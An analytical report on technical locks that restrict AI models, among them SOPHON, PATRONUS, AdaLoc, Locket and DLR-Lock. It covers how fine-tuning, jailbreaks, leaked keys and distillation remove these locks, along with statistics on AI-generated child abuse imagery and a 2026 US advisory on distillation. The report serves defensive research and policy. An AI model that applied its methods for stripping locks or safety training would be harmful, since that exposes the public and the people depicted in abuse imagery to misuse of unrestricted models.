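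The IWF counted 8,029 realistic AI-made abuse images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443 and account for the whole increase. By subtraction, still images fell from about 7,000 to about 4,600. In the first half of 2026, the IWF assessed 6,310 still images, 40% more than in all of 2025, as bdnews24.com reported in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026). These figures count what analysts found and assessed, so they partly reflect where the analysts looked.

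The AI-generated videos are also more extreme than other abuse videos. In 2025, 65% of them fell into the most severe category in UK law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos the IWF saw.

Children are also reporting more fake images of themselves. Under-18s in the UK can ask Report Remove, a confidential service, for help with sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026). Analysts judged that 268 of the 2026 reports contained material that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse, up from 221 in all of 2025. The child decides whether to call an image fake, and the term covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI.

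International figures are far larger. UNICEF (2026) cites a study it carried out with Interpol and ECPAT, a network of organisations that campaign against the sexual exploitation of children. In 11 countries, at least 1.2 million children said someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. In some of those countries, one child in 25 reported this.

None of these totals separates altered models from other tools. Some images come from "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. In one Spanish case from 2023, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of such apps, and the 11 people identified as making or sharing the images were boys. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) links the wider growth to the release of open image models in 2021 and 2022, and cites reports from 2023 that weaknesses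 in AI tools, including ways around their safety measures, were adding to it. The 202 models on the forum and the variants that Hawkins counted are direct evidence of alteration, but the share of the images that came from altered models is unknown.

The IWF's observations suggest that access to the weights matters a great deal to offenders on these forums. They prefer open models, which they can run on their own machines without moderation. They advise each other against online services, which could trace them, and some forums ban members who try to use such services for this purpose.

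A picture harms the people it shows whether or not the events in it took place. The IWF cites a 2017 survey in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection questioned survivors whose abuse had been recorded. Nearly 70% constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. The survey predates today's image generators, but a model trained on a survivor's face can produce new recognisable images for as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model.

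When a model reproduces the likeness of an identifiable child, that child is harmed whatever the viewer does next, even if, as some people argue, synthetic images could spare other children by giving offenders a substitute. The IWF finds no evidence of such substitution and cites research by Protect Children, a Finnish organisation, in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing abuse material. That result is weak evidence that the images caused the behaviour, because the respondents already used such material, the survey wasn't specifically about synthetic images, and some of them might have sought contact anyway.

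Synthetic images can also waste investigators' time. Sometimes IWF analysts can tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know the event never happened. An investigator without that knowledge could spend days looking for evidence of an assault that did not occur, while other children wait for help.

### Dangerous abilities

A lock may also block an ability that could hurt people who have no connection with the model, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack. Hong and colleagues point out that an owner can use non-transferable learning to build such a lock, by treating examples of safe behaviour as the authorised domain and harmful material as the unauthorised one. They are concerned about services that let customers fine-tune a language model on their own data, because harmful examples in that data, whether included deliberately or by accident, can weaken the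 model's refusals.

Partial removal may be enough to create this kind of danger, because an attacker who can test each answer needs only one that works. If a partly unlocked model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). A model too unreliable to interpret a patient's scan could therefore still be useful for a crime. The danger is smaller when each test is slow, expensive or likely to expose the attacker.

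Removing one model's lock changes little if anyone can download an unrestricted model with the same ability. Researchers who work on domain locks argue that restored abilities could endanger the public, but they do not document any injury that resulted from a restored ability.

### Harm from the lock itself

A working lock can also harm people, including patients at the hospital that paid for the model, because it can cause more errors on data the customer is authorised to use. On the benchmark's animal and vehicle pictures, an ordinary model makes 118 errors per 1,000 on authorised data. The H-NTL lock raises this to 128, and SOPHON raises it to 305.

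Slight changes in the authorised data can make a locked model much less accurate. When Hong, Shen and Liu added the faintest noise in their test to handwritten digits, both locked models still classified at least 98.6% of them correctly. At the next noise level, the CUTI-domain model's accuracy fell to about chance. One level higher, the NTL model scored 29.9%, compared with 72.1% for an unlocked model. A hospital that tested its locked model only on clean images would not discover this problem.

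The mistakes are more dangerous because the locked models gave nearly all unauthorised pictures the same label, although their training had only pushed them to be wrong. They also tended to give that label to authorised pictures with a little noise. If the label were "no tumour" and an ageing scanner added noise to its pictures, most of the wrong readings would be all-clears.

Hong, Shen and Liu explain this by examining how the loss changes when they shift the model's parameters slightly. The loss rises steeply on authorised data but stays fairly flat on unauthorised data. Earlier research associates flat regions with behaviour that carries over to new data, and steep ones with behaviour that does not. So the model's tendency to fail carries over to unfamiliar images more readily than its accuracy does.

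A lock aimed at one domain can also disable the model in others the owner didn't mean to block. An unlocked digit model correctly read 37.9% of house numbers and 35.3% of a set of computer-generated digits. Two locked versions, trained to fail on a different set of digits, scored between 10.0% and 13.5% on these two sets. Similarly, if a company locks its model against one rival's scanner, the model may also stop working on a third manufacturer's machine. An owner who wants to block everything outside the authorised domain would welcome that, but a hospital told only about the first rival's scanner could be unprepared for the failure.

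These failures come from experiments on small image classifiers, and there is no documented case of a locked model injuring a patient.

### Who gains from removal

Some people gain from removal because the lock was hurting them. The 2024 attack cut the SOPHON model's errors on authorised data from 305 to 162 per 1,000, so a licensed hospital might give its patients better readings by removing a similar lock. Removal could also let a hospital that replaces its scanner keep using a model it has already paid for. Researchers and auditors can use removal to check whether a restriction works as its owner claims.

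Other gains harm someone else or put them at risk. The clinic across town saves a licence fee, but its patients may be harmed by wrong answers. A reseller can charge for a model it did not build. Offenders who alter image generators gain material to trade or sell, which harms the people in the images.

Removing a lock doesn't always help a licensed hospital, even on its own scans. Removing the H-NTL lock raised errors on authorised data from 128 to 137 per 1,000. A hospital with that lock would have reason to remove it only if it wanted to use the model on other data or worried about how the lock behaved on noisy scans.

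## Which technical defences make a restriction harder to remove?

An owner who hands over a model's weights cannot make a restriction permanent. Whatever changes the owner makes to those weights, anyone with enough data and computing power can train a replacement or copy the model's behaviour by distillation. A technical defence can at most make removing the restriction about as hard as training a replacement.

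Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, turn that idea into a definition for fine-tuning locks. A lock has strength κ if, for every new task and every level of performance p:

cost(locked model → p) ≥ κ × cost(unlocked model → p)

Cost here means the fewest GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) that any successful method needs, including trial runs. If adapting the ordinary model takes 10 GPU-hours and κ is 6, adapting the locked one takes at least 60. This is a demanding standard, because a lock that withstands nine methods still fails to meet it if a tenth adapts the model in fewer than 60 GPU-hours.

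They also assume that the attacker knows how the lock works and lacks only secret information such as a key. This is Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883. The assumption is realistic because researchers publish their methods and anyone with the weights can inspect them. A simple lock shows why this assumption matters. In many networks, an owner can divide all the weights in one layer by 1,000 and multiply those in the next layer by 1,000. The output stays the same, but fine-tuning goes wrong because the second layer magnifies every small change in the first. An attacker who knows the trick will notice that the weights in the two layers differ greatly in size and can rebalance them with almost no effort.

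### Hardening the domain lock

The 2024 attack by Hong, Shen and Liu exploited the way locked models mislabel slightly noisy authorised images. The same paper explores a fix, in which the owner also trains the model to label slightly altered copies of those images correctly. In the hospital example, the company would blur or add noise to copies of some licensed scans and keep the correct diagnoses attached.

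In their experiments, this made the locks more resistant to their attack. It should also help the hospital's patients, since the model would work better with an ageing scanner. But if the owner makes the alterations too strong, the altered scans start to resemble those from a rival's machine, and the training teaches the model to read images the lock is meant to exclude.

The repair addresses an attacker who has only authorised data, such as the licensed hospital, but not the clinic across town, which has its own scans to train on. Resisting the attack that prompted the repair is also a weaker test than resisting someone who knows about the repair and designs a new attack to get around it.

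### Simulating the attacker

SOPHON, the fine-tuning lock by Deng and colleagues, tries to anticipate attackers who have unauthorised data. The training program repeats two stages:

1. It copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the restricted data, as an attacker would, for 50 steps. It measures the copy's errors after every step, then changes the original model so that future copies will make more of them.
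2. It trains the original model normally on authorised data, to repair any damage.

The program varies the size of the steps and the number of examples in each batch so that the model becomes resistant to more than one style of attack.

The main experiment started with a model that recognised ten easy kinds of photograph. It tested whether the defence could stop an attacker from adapting the model to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The attacker updated the whole model for 20 epochs (passes through the attacker's data), or 5,000 steps.

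| Attacker's starting point | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs |
|---|---|
| No model (training from scratch) | 62.7% |
| Ordinary model | 84.8% |
| Model locked with the original NTL method | 84.4% |
| Model locked with SOPHON | 15.2% |

By this measure, an attacker would do far better training a model from scratch than starting from the SOPHON model. The protection reduced accuracy on the original task from 99.6% to 96.2%, so errors rose from 4 to 38 per 1,000.

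The result depends on how the attacker trains. The figures in the table come from one optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. Deng and colleagues also tried three optimisers that adjust their own step sizes. Accuracy was still rising after 20 epochs, and they continued to 50. Two of the three then reached 75.6% and 78.8%, while the third averaged 49.8% but varied enormously between runs. Deng and colleagues put the attacker's gain at 10 to 13 points over training from scratch, for about ten times the effort. An attacker with little data and plenty of computing time might well accept that trade-off.

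One likely reason is that the simulated attacks lasted only 50 steps, while 50 epochs amount to about 12,500 steps. One of the two successful optimisers was also used in the simulations, so they included the right kind of attack but didn't run it for long enough. The later benchmark, in which labelled unauthorised data completely undid a SOPHON lock, supports this explanation.

Longer simulations would need more computation, and Deng and colleagues already call the method computationally intensive. They give no total, but their default settings of 800 rounds, each with three simulated attacks of 50 steps, suggest 120,000 simulated steps, or 24 times as many as the 5,000-step attack. They reduced the computation with an approximation that ignores some of the ways a change to the original model affects the later copies, and they warn that this may make the lock less accurate. The same number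 of steps would take far more computation on a large language model, which has billions of parameters, than on their model, which had 54 million. The owner also needs examples of whatever the lock should prevent.

Some of the same researchers have applied the idea to image generators, where the documented harm is greatest. Developers often attach a separate filter that checks each finished picture, but anyone with the generator's code can delete it. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) builds the filter into the decoder, the part of the generator that turns an internal description into a picture. It trains the decoder to produce a blank image when the description is of unsafe content, then hardens the generator with simulated fine-tuning attacks.

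After 500 steps of malicious fine-tuning, the protected image generator still produced no recognisable content in response to unsafe prompts, according to an automatic score of how well a picture matches its prompt. Two earlier defences failed, one after about two steps and the other after about ten. The improvement is large, but 500 steps is a short training run, and Li and colleagues claim resistance only up to a given amount of fine-tuning. The offenders described in the previous section share altered models, so one person who trained for longer could supply an unrestricted model to all of them.

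Sakamoto and colleagues doubt that owners can get far by using training to find weights that resist further training, because attackers have the same tools. They tested this on a small network that reads handwritten digits, trying to keep its outputs the same while pushing its weights towards a state that should be hard to fine-tune. They tried 29 settings for the balance between these two aims and three step sizes. No run achieved both aims, even though the rescaling trick proves that such weights exist. The result supports their doubt but doesn't prove it, because they measured difficulty indirectly, by how far the weights had moved and how sharply the loss curved around them.

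### Key locks

A key lock avoids this problem because the attacker lacks the key and has to make up for it through training. But a model in use needs updates, and earlier key locks stop working once someone fine-tunes the locked model. The owner then has to lock the model again and send every customer a new copy.

AdaLoc, the key lock in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, uses some of the model's own weights as the key. The owner ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their weights, takes the top 5%, stores their weights as the key, and sets those weights to zero in the distributed copy. Anyone with the key can restore them. For each later update, the owner retrains only those weights and sends out a new key.

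Large weights suit this purpose because they contribute most to the output, so removing them does the most damage. They also tend to change most in ordinary fine-tuning, so retraining them alone achieves nearly as much as retraining everything. The paper proves that removing a share α of the largest weights in each of L layers shrinks an upper limit on how much the output can vary to at most (1 − α)ᴸ of its former value. With α at 0.05 and 16 layers, the limit is guaranteed to fall only to 44%, which would hardly make a model useless. The damage in experiments was much greater than the proof guarantees, and accuracy without the key fell close to the level of guessing. An image model's accuracy on 100 classes fell from 81.4% to 1.2%, and that of a language model that sorted news into four topics fell from 87.2% to 25.3%.

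Updating only the key lowers accuracy on some tasks. When the researchers adapted an image network from digits to CIFAR-10, it reached 91.3% accuracy if they updated only the key and 94.3% if they updated everything. On a test of sentiment in tweets, one language model scored 66.2% with key-only updates and 74.5% with full updates. On several other tasks, updating only the key worked slightly better.

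The paper also tests an attacker who has the locked weights and 20% of the relevant data. Fine-tuning recovered at most 28.3% accuracy on pictures of clothing and 26.6% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and the key gives more than 91%. This shows that the locked weights are a poor starting point, but the attacker might do better by training a new model from scratch. Deng and colleagues reached 62.7% with a new model trained on half of CIFAR-10, so one trained on less data might still beat 26.6%.

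AdaLoc assumes that the owner keeps the key safe, usually in a protected part of a computer's hardware, which according to the paper typically has around 10 megabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, that is enough for the key to a network of 100 million parameters, but the key to a model with 7 billion would need 700 megabytes. An attacker can see which weights are missing, since they are all zero, so the lock depends entirely on keeping their original values secret. The paper does not consider attackers who use their knowledge of how AdaLoc chooses the key, although Kerckhoffs's principle requires an owner to consider them. A customer with the key also has a model that works on any data, so AdaLoc would keep the clinic from using a stolen copy but would not restrict the hospital to data from its own scanner.

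Other key locks need no training. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a lock made by editing a few weights of a finished model by hand. The edits insert a disruptor, which corrupts the model's internal signals, and a detector, which switches the disruptor off when it finds the key, a particular small patch in the corner of the image. Customers' software adds the patch to every image, and the model then works almost as well as before.

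Because the detector's weights are random, an ordinary image is very unlikely to set it off, and none did in the experiments. The randomness also lets the owner give each customer a different key. For two random detectors with d weights each, the chance that their similarity exceeds θ (1 means identical) is below exp(−dθ²/2). With 1,000 weights and θ at 0.3, that is less than one in 10¹⁹. If a key leaks, the owner can replace the lock without training data and with little computing time.

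But a leaked patch unlocks every copy made for that customer, and a patch is easy to copy because it's part of an image. The lock also relies more on concealment than AdaLoc does. Sutton and colleagues present a simple version with one detector and one disruptor, suggest using several of each, and leave owners to hide them. They argue that even mild disguise makes a lock hard to find among millions of weights. This may deter a casual thief, but someone who has read the paper knows what to look for. The paper also proves that small changes to the weights, such as those from light fine-tuning, will not make ordinary images set off the detector. It doesn't prove any limit on how much accuracy an attacker could regain by training the rest of the network to work around the disruptor. Tests of earlier key locks in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* show that this risk is real.

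### Feature locks for language models

A company that sells access to a chatbot may want to charge separately for abilities such as mathematics or writing database queries. One method is password locking, in which the owner fine-tunes the model to withhold an ability unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. But customers can share the password, and attackers may be able to guess it or extract it from the model.

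*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) locks features without a password. The company keeps one unrestricted model and trains an adapter for each feature it wants to lock. Each adapter is a set of extra weights, less than 2% of the model's size, that makes the model refuse one kind of request while it is attached. When a customer logs in, the company's software checks which features they have paid for and attaches the adapters for the rest, which takes about a second. If the company used separate fine-tuned models instead, it would need one for every combination of locked features, which means 15 models for four features or 255 for eight.

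The training program finds the small disturbance to the model's internal signals that would do most to make it answer, then trains the adapter to refuse despite it. The method resembles SOPHON's simulated attacks, but it is meant to make refusals hard to bypass with clever prompts rather than with further training.

Each adapter pushes the model towards refusing, and combining several made it refuse everything. To prevent this, He and colleagues limit the combined effect. They measure an adapter's strength in each layer by its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input. They then scale the combined adapters down if their norm exceeds a set fraction of the strongest single adapter's. In one test the best fraction was 0.8, which kept every locked feature locked without harming the unlocked one.

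The comparison used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On a model specialised in mathematics, both methods completely blocked the locked subject when only one was locked. The password method also lowered the model's summarising score by 12 points, although summarising should have been unaffected, while Locket did not lower it. When mathematics and database queries were both locked, the password-locked model still solved 35% of the mathematics problems without the password, compared with 40% for the original model. The model locked with Locket solved none.

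The gap in resistance to jailbreaks was larger. Four types of attack bypassed the password locks in 12% to 97% of attempts, and Locket in no more than 5%. Any reply without typical words of refusal counted as a success, so some successes may have been useless answers.

Features overlap, which limits how precisely anyone can lock them. Locking general knowledge in one model reduced its mathematics score from 28% to 22%, because the general-knowledge questions included some mathematics. He et al. also reject the simpler option of a filter that screens prompts, arguing that it would need training for too many combinations of features. That seems overstated, since a company could train one detector per feature and use only those it needs for a given customer. Customers have no password to pass on, but they could still share an account.

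Locket protects a model only while the company hosts it. The underlying model is unrestricted, so anyone who obtains its weights can run it without the adapters. A company worried about leaks would also need a restriction built into the weights.

### Making a model cheap to run but costly to adapt

Sakamoto and colleagues designed DLR-Lock for owners who want to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and inspect the model, but don't want people to fine-tune it for other purposes. DLR-Lock relies on a difference between running a neural network and training it.

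To run a network, a computer passes the input through one layer after another, and it can discard each layer's result once it has computed the next. Training adds a second pass, from the last layer back to the first, to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. That calculation needs the results from the first pass, so the computer must either compute them again or keep them all in memory, which takes more memory as the number of layers grows.

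DLR-Lock replaces each wide block of a language model with a chain of about 140 to 150 very thin layers that together have roughly the same number of parameters. In a model that represents each token (a word or part of a word) by 1,024 numbers, anyone training a chain of 143 layers must store at least 146,000 numbers per token for each block. Someone who only runs the model can discard these intermediate results along the way. If d is the width of the representation and r is the width of the narrow part of each thin layer, the memory needed for simple fine-tuning in theory grows at least in proportion to d/r, provided that the intermediate results take up most of the memory.

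The owner creates the chains by distillation, first training each to imitate the block it replaces, then training all of them together to match the original model's output. Locking a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, reduced its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 40.3% to 36.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model lost nearly a quarter of its advantage over chance. Scores fell by one to five points on some other tests and did not fall on one.

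The lock also slowed the model, by an amount the owner can choose. With the strongest lock, an 8-billion-parameter version took 1.22 times as long to process texts of about 32,000 tokens and 2.35 times as long for texts of about 1,000. With chains of 35 layers, those figures fell to 1.04 and 1.24. All of these measurements relied on special software that the owner would have to supply.

Sakamoto and colleagues then fine-tuned the locked and unlocked versions of the small model on Wikipedia articles. The unlocked model matched the locked model's best result with 4.8 times fewer tokens. The locked model also needed a third more computation per token, because it recomputed intermediate results to save memory, so in total it needed 6.4 times as much computation (4.8 × 4/3). It took 109 times as much processor time, but the researchers say this overstates the difference for an attacker who has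 optimised the software. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best result, and at the highest learning rate its training broke down.

Knowing how the lock works helped little in the other attacks they tried or analysed. Leaving the thin layers unchanged and training only the rest still requires most of the memory, and so does adding small adapters. The more serious threat is that an attacker could turn the chains back into ordinary blocks. They estimate that this would take about as many resources as the locking did, and stress that the attacker would also need text similar to what the owner used.

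That cost may not be high enough. With their settings, locking used just under 3 billion tokens of text, while developers now commonly train language models on trillions. One group could pay to reverse the lock and publish the unlocked model, which everyone else could then fine-tune at the normal cost. The lock therefore mostly delays the first release in a community that shares models, although the factor of 6.4 applies in full to a single person with a modest budget and one task in mind.

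The lock also applies whatever the model is being trained to do. An attacker can't avoid it by choosing clever training data, but a hospital that wants to adapt a published model to its own scanner faces the same penalty.

### Protecting the data instead of the model

The archive in the hospital example has a different problem. It wants only the licensed model to be able to read its scans, but it has no control over other models. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes altering the scans before they are released. The paper calls the altered scans non-transferable examples.

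The method uses the fact that some changes to a network's input don't affect the output of its first layer. For example, if the first layer only adds two pixel values together, adding 5 to the first pixel and subtracting 5 from the second leaves the sum unchanged, so the rest of the network receives the same input as before. Another model's first layer might subtract the second pixel from the first, and the same change would raise its output by 10.

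Real first layers take in hundreds of values at a time, so there are many changes that they ignore or nearly ignore. Write the first layer of the authorised model as a matrix W and the alteration as δ. Then:

W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, lists the directions in which an input can change and how strongly W responds to each. The archive adds random noise made only from directions whose response is below a small threshold τ, so W's response to the noise, Wδ, is at most τ times the size of the noise. Models with different weights have different insensitive directions, so the same noise obscures the image for them. The calculation takes a fraction of a second for each model, and altering an image then takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

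In a test with two models that answer questions about images, the authorised model's score fell from 72.7% to 72.6%, while the unauthorised model's fell from 78.8% to 18.3%. In tests of ordinary image recognition, even a model with the same design as the authorised one but different weights scored between 0.0% and 1.2% on a set of 1,000 classes. Some authorised models' scores dropped more, including one that fell from 80.9% to 71.7%.

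Wang and colleagues also let attackers train the models on altered images with correct labels. The models still scored between 10% and 11% on ten classes, about the same as guessing. However, the attackers trained for only three epochs, and SOPHON's resistance to some optimisers disappeared only after dozens of epochs.

To make the alteration, the archive needs the authorised model's weights, or at least those of its first layer, so the model's owner must cooperate. The protection also depends on other people not having those weights. Anyone who had them could run the authorised model, and could also work out which directions contain the noise. An archive therefore gains little protection by choosing a model whose weights are public, as they were for the models in the experiments.

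Altering the images also has practical drawbacks. The altered images look like noise to a person, so a radiologist could not check the model's reading against the released scan. Saving the images in a compressed format reduced one authorised model's accuracy from nearly 99% to 68.4%. If an altered scan reaches the wrong model by mistake, the model gives a wrong answer without warning, which is the same danger that domain locks pose to patients.

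### Leaving the ability out

All the defences so far restrict an ability the model already has. A developer can also try to prevent the model from acquiring the ability by removing the relevant material from the training data. If this works, a jailbreak can't unlock the ability, because the model never learned it.

The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained it on data that safety filters had screened. Li and colleagues count this retraining among the defences that fail against someone who has the model's weights and can change them.

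Removal is also less promising for abilities such as hacking, which depend mainly on general skills. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find mistakes in it and work through a long technical task can discover many weaknesses without having seen a description of an attack. Removing those skills too would ruin the model for programmers. A filter would probably also miss some relevant material in ordinary discussions of software faults, where such material is hard to distinguish from harmless text.

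Removing an ability should work better when the ability depends on specific facts that the model cannot easily work out for itself. Even then, someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing material if they can find it. This takes more work than switching a hidden ability back on, because they have to collect the material and train the model on it.

### Which defence answers which kind of access?

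The table assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works.

| Defence | Against query access | Against weights access | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain lock trained on altered authorised data | Unclear | Helps against attackers with only authorised data | Unauthorised data, or a new attack |
| Simulated fine-tuning attacks (SOPHON, Patronus) | Blocks ordinary use of the restricted ability | Slows fine-tuning | Longer training |
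| Key made of the model's own weights (AdaLoc) | Depends on who may query the unlocked model | Strong in tests while the key is secret | A leaked key, or training a new model |
| Key patch added to images | Blocks users without the patch | Depends on how well the owner hides the lock | A leaked patch |
| Adapters that lock features (Locket) | Strong in tests | None | Running the model without the adapters |
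| Thin layers that make training expensive (DLR-Lock) | Not designed for this | Raises the cost of adapting the model, but leaves it free to run | Reversing the lock once and sharing the result |
| Non-transferable examples | Makes the data useless to other models, however the attacker runs them | Same, unless the attacker has the authorised model's weights | The authorised model's weights, or the original data |
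| Removing material from training | Reduces the ability | Reduces the ability | General skills, or fine-tuning on the missing material |

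## How can an owner limit the damage if the restriction fails?

The company in the hospital example can take measures that still work if the lock fails. It can keep the model on its own servers, limit what customers send and receive, and mark the model so that the company can recognise a stolen copy. It can also improve its server controls as soon as it discovers a weakness, but it cannot fix a weak lock in weights that someone else already holds.

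### Hosting the model

If the company hosts the model, the hospital sends in scans and receives readings. Nobody outside the company can retrain the weights without breaking into its servers.

A company that hosts its model can also see how customers use it. Anthropic runs its Claude language models mainly this way. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that its staff stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and surveillance. A company that had handed out the weights could have seen little of this. The report covers only what Anthropic caught, and nobody knows how much it missed.

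Hosting also lets the company screen each scan before the model reads it. The service can then openly refuse a scan from an unlicensed machine instead of returning an unreliable label. But if the hospital sends 500 scans a day and the screen wrongly rejects 1%, five patients a day wait for someone to read their scans by hand. The screen can also accept scans from unlicensed machines. An image file usually records which machine produced it, but people can edit that record. A screen that examines the image itself will struggle, as a lock does, to tell two similar scanners apart.

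Hosting has other drawbacks for honest customers. Patients' scans leave the hospital, and readings stop whenever the network or the company's service goes down. The company also decides when to change the model, so a hospital that has tested one version may not be able to keep it.

### Limiting what each customer gets

A hosted classifier can return a single label instead of a probability for every label. This gives less information to anyone training a copy by distillation, although Xiang and colleagues' jailbreak of domain locks still worked when the attacker saw only labels. It also gives less information to the radiologist. A tumour probability of 51% calls for a second look, while 99% may not, and the label "tumour" hides the difference. A company could return a few bands, such as "unlikely", "uncertain" and "likely", and keep much of the medical value. Chatbot developers face a similar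 choice about whether to show a model's reasoning, which helps users check an answer but also helps a rival train a copy.

Query limits slow copying. Suppose the hospital reads up to 200 scans a day and the company allows 300. A rival who wanted 100,000 labelled scans would need about eleven months with one account, but just over three days with 100 accounts. The limit works only if the company can tell that the 100 accounts belong to the same customer. The limit can also stop an honest hospital from clearing a backlog after its scanner breaks down.

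A company that sells to a dozen hospitals can easily check its customers' identity, because it signs a contract with each of them anyway. For a chatbot with millions of users, the checks cause delay, require the developer to store personal documents, and exclude people without the right ones. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to access, and that their efforts to detect and prevent misuse have had mixed success.

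### Secure hardware

Some hospitals cannot send scans to an outside server. The company could install the model at the hospital inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and closed to the rest of the machine. The weights arrive encrypted. The enclave sends the company a signed record of the software it is running, and the company releases the decryption key only if that software is unchanged. The hospital's staff get readings but can't copy the weights.

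An enclave could in principle enforce the contract more exactly than a domain lock. If the licensed scanner added a digital signature to every image, the enclave's software could refuse any image without a valid signature, even one from another machine of the same make. This would depend on the scanner's manufacturer adding the signatures and keeping the signing keys safe.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* cites Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in enclaves, as an example of this kind of protection. It notes that an enclave protects a model only while the model stays inside. If a working copy gets out, through a licensing deal or an installation on a customer's ordinary machines, the hardware no longer restricts its use. The paper therefore recommends combining enclaves with key locks and storing the key in the enclave. It does not consider attackers who break the hardware itself.

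The hospital would have to buy suitable processors and run only software that the company had approved. If the company went out of business, the hospital might be unable to restart the model. Independent auditors would also need the owner's cooperation to examine the weights.

### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Neither a server nor an enclave prevents distillation, because a customer can save the answers and use them to train another model. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), alleges that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024.

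| Company | Models it allegedly copied from | Main abilities it allegedly took |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, acting as an agent |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok | Software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Claude, GPT | Software engineering, customer service, creating images and characters |
| MiniMax | Claude, Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering |
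| StepFun | Claude, GPT | Coding, acting as an agent |
| Z.AI | Claude, GPT | Reasoning |

The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to the scale and to how the companies got access, which they say broke the American developers' terms of use. They also allege that the copying saved the companies a great deal of time and money. They call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model misleading because it leaves out the actual cost of the distilled data.

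A distilled copy may also lack the original's restrictions. White House official Michael Kratsios warned in April that distillation can strip away guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", Chan reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request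 for comment.

The commerce ministry had made a more specific argument in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. In a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry pointed to the very short interval between the release of American and Chinese models, which would leave little time for copying. The argument is weak if copying can begin as soon as a model comes out. According to the security news site CyberInsider, the agencies allege that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

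The ministry's accusation of a double standard is more convincing. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaints about distillation alongside the company's 2025 agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

Researchers also doubted the evidence about Kimi K3 in July, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). The September advisory is more detailed, but some of its details are inconsistent. It alleges that DeepSeek copied from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those two American models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which might explain part of the discrepancy, but the printed dates cannot be right. The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose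 weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

The agencies' claim about the Chinese government is weaker than their claims about the companies. They allege that the copying happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they offer this as an inference, without direct evidence that the state directed the work.

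### What the agencies recommend

The agencies want American developers to look for unusual patterns of use, alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share information about suspicious accounts. They also recommend limiting queries, making outputs less revealing, tightening access controls, and running tests in which people play the attacker.

Suspicious patterns include a consumer subscription with as much traffic as a large business, and a new account that immediately reaches its limit. Checking accounts one at a time isn't enough. According to Anthropic figures that Fortune reported in February, three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 per account, which an enthusiastic honest user could also reach. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes one network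 of more than 20,000 accounts that replaced each banned account with a new one.

The content of a request also may not reveal whether the user is training a rival model. A teacher and someone training a rival model might both ask a chatbot to grade an answer and explain its reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an industry brief, acknowledges that the methods it warns about also have harmless uses.

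Altering the answers is the most controversial recommendation. A developer could send suspects to a weaker model, make the model reason less deeply, or vary its style and how it reaches a correct answer. The agencies advise against telling suspects about the change because they might then look for a way around it, but they think developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

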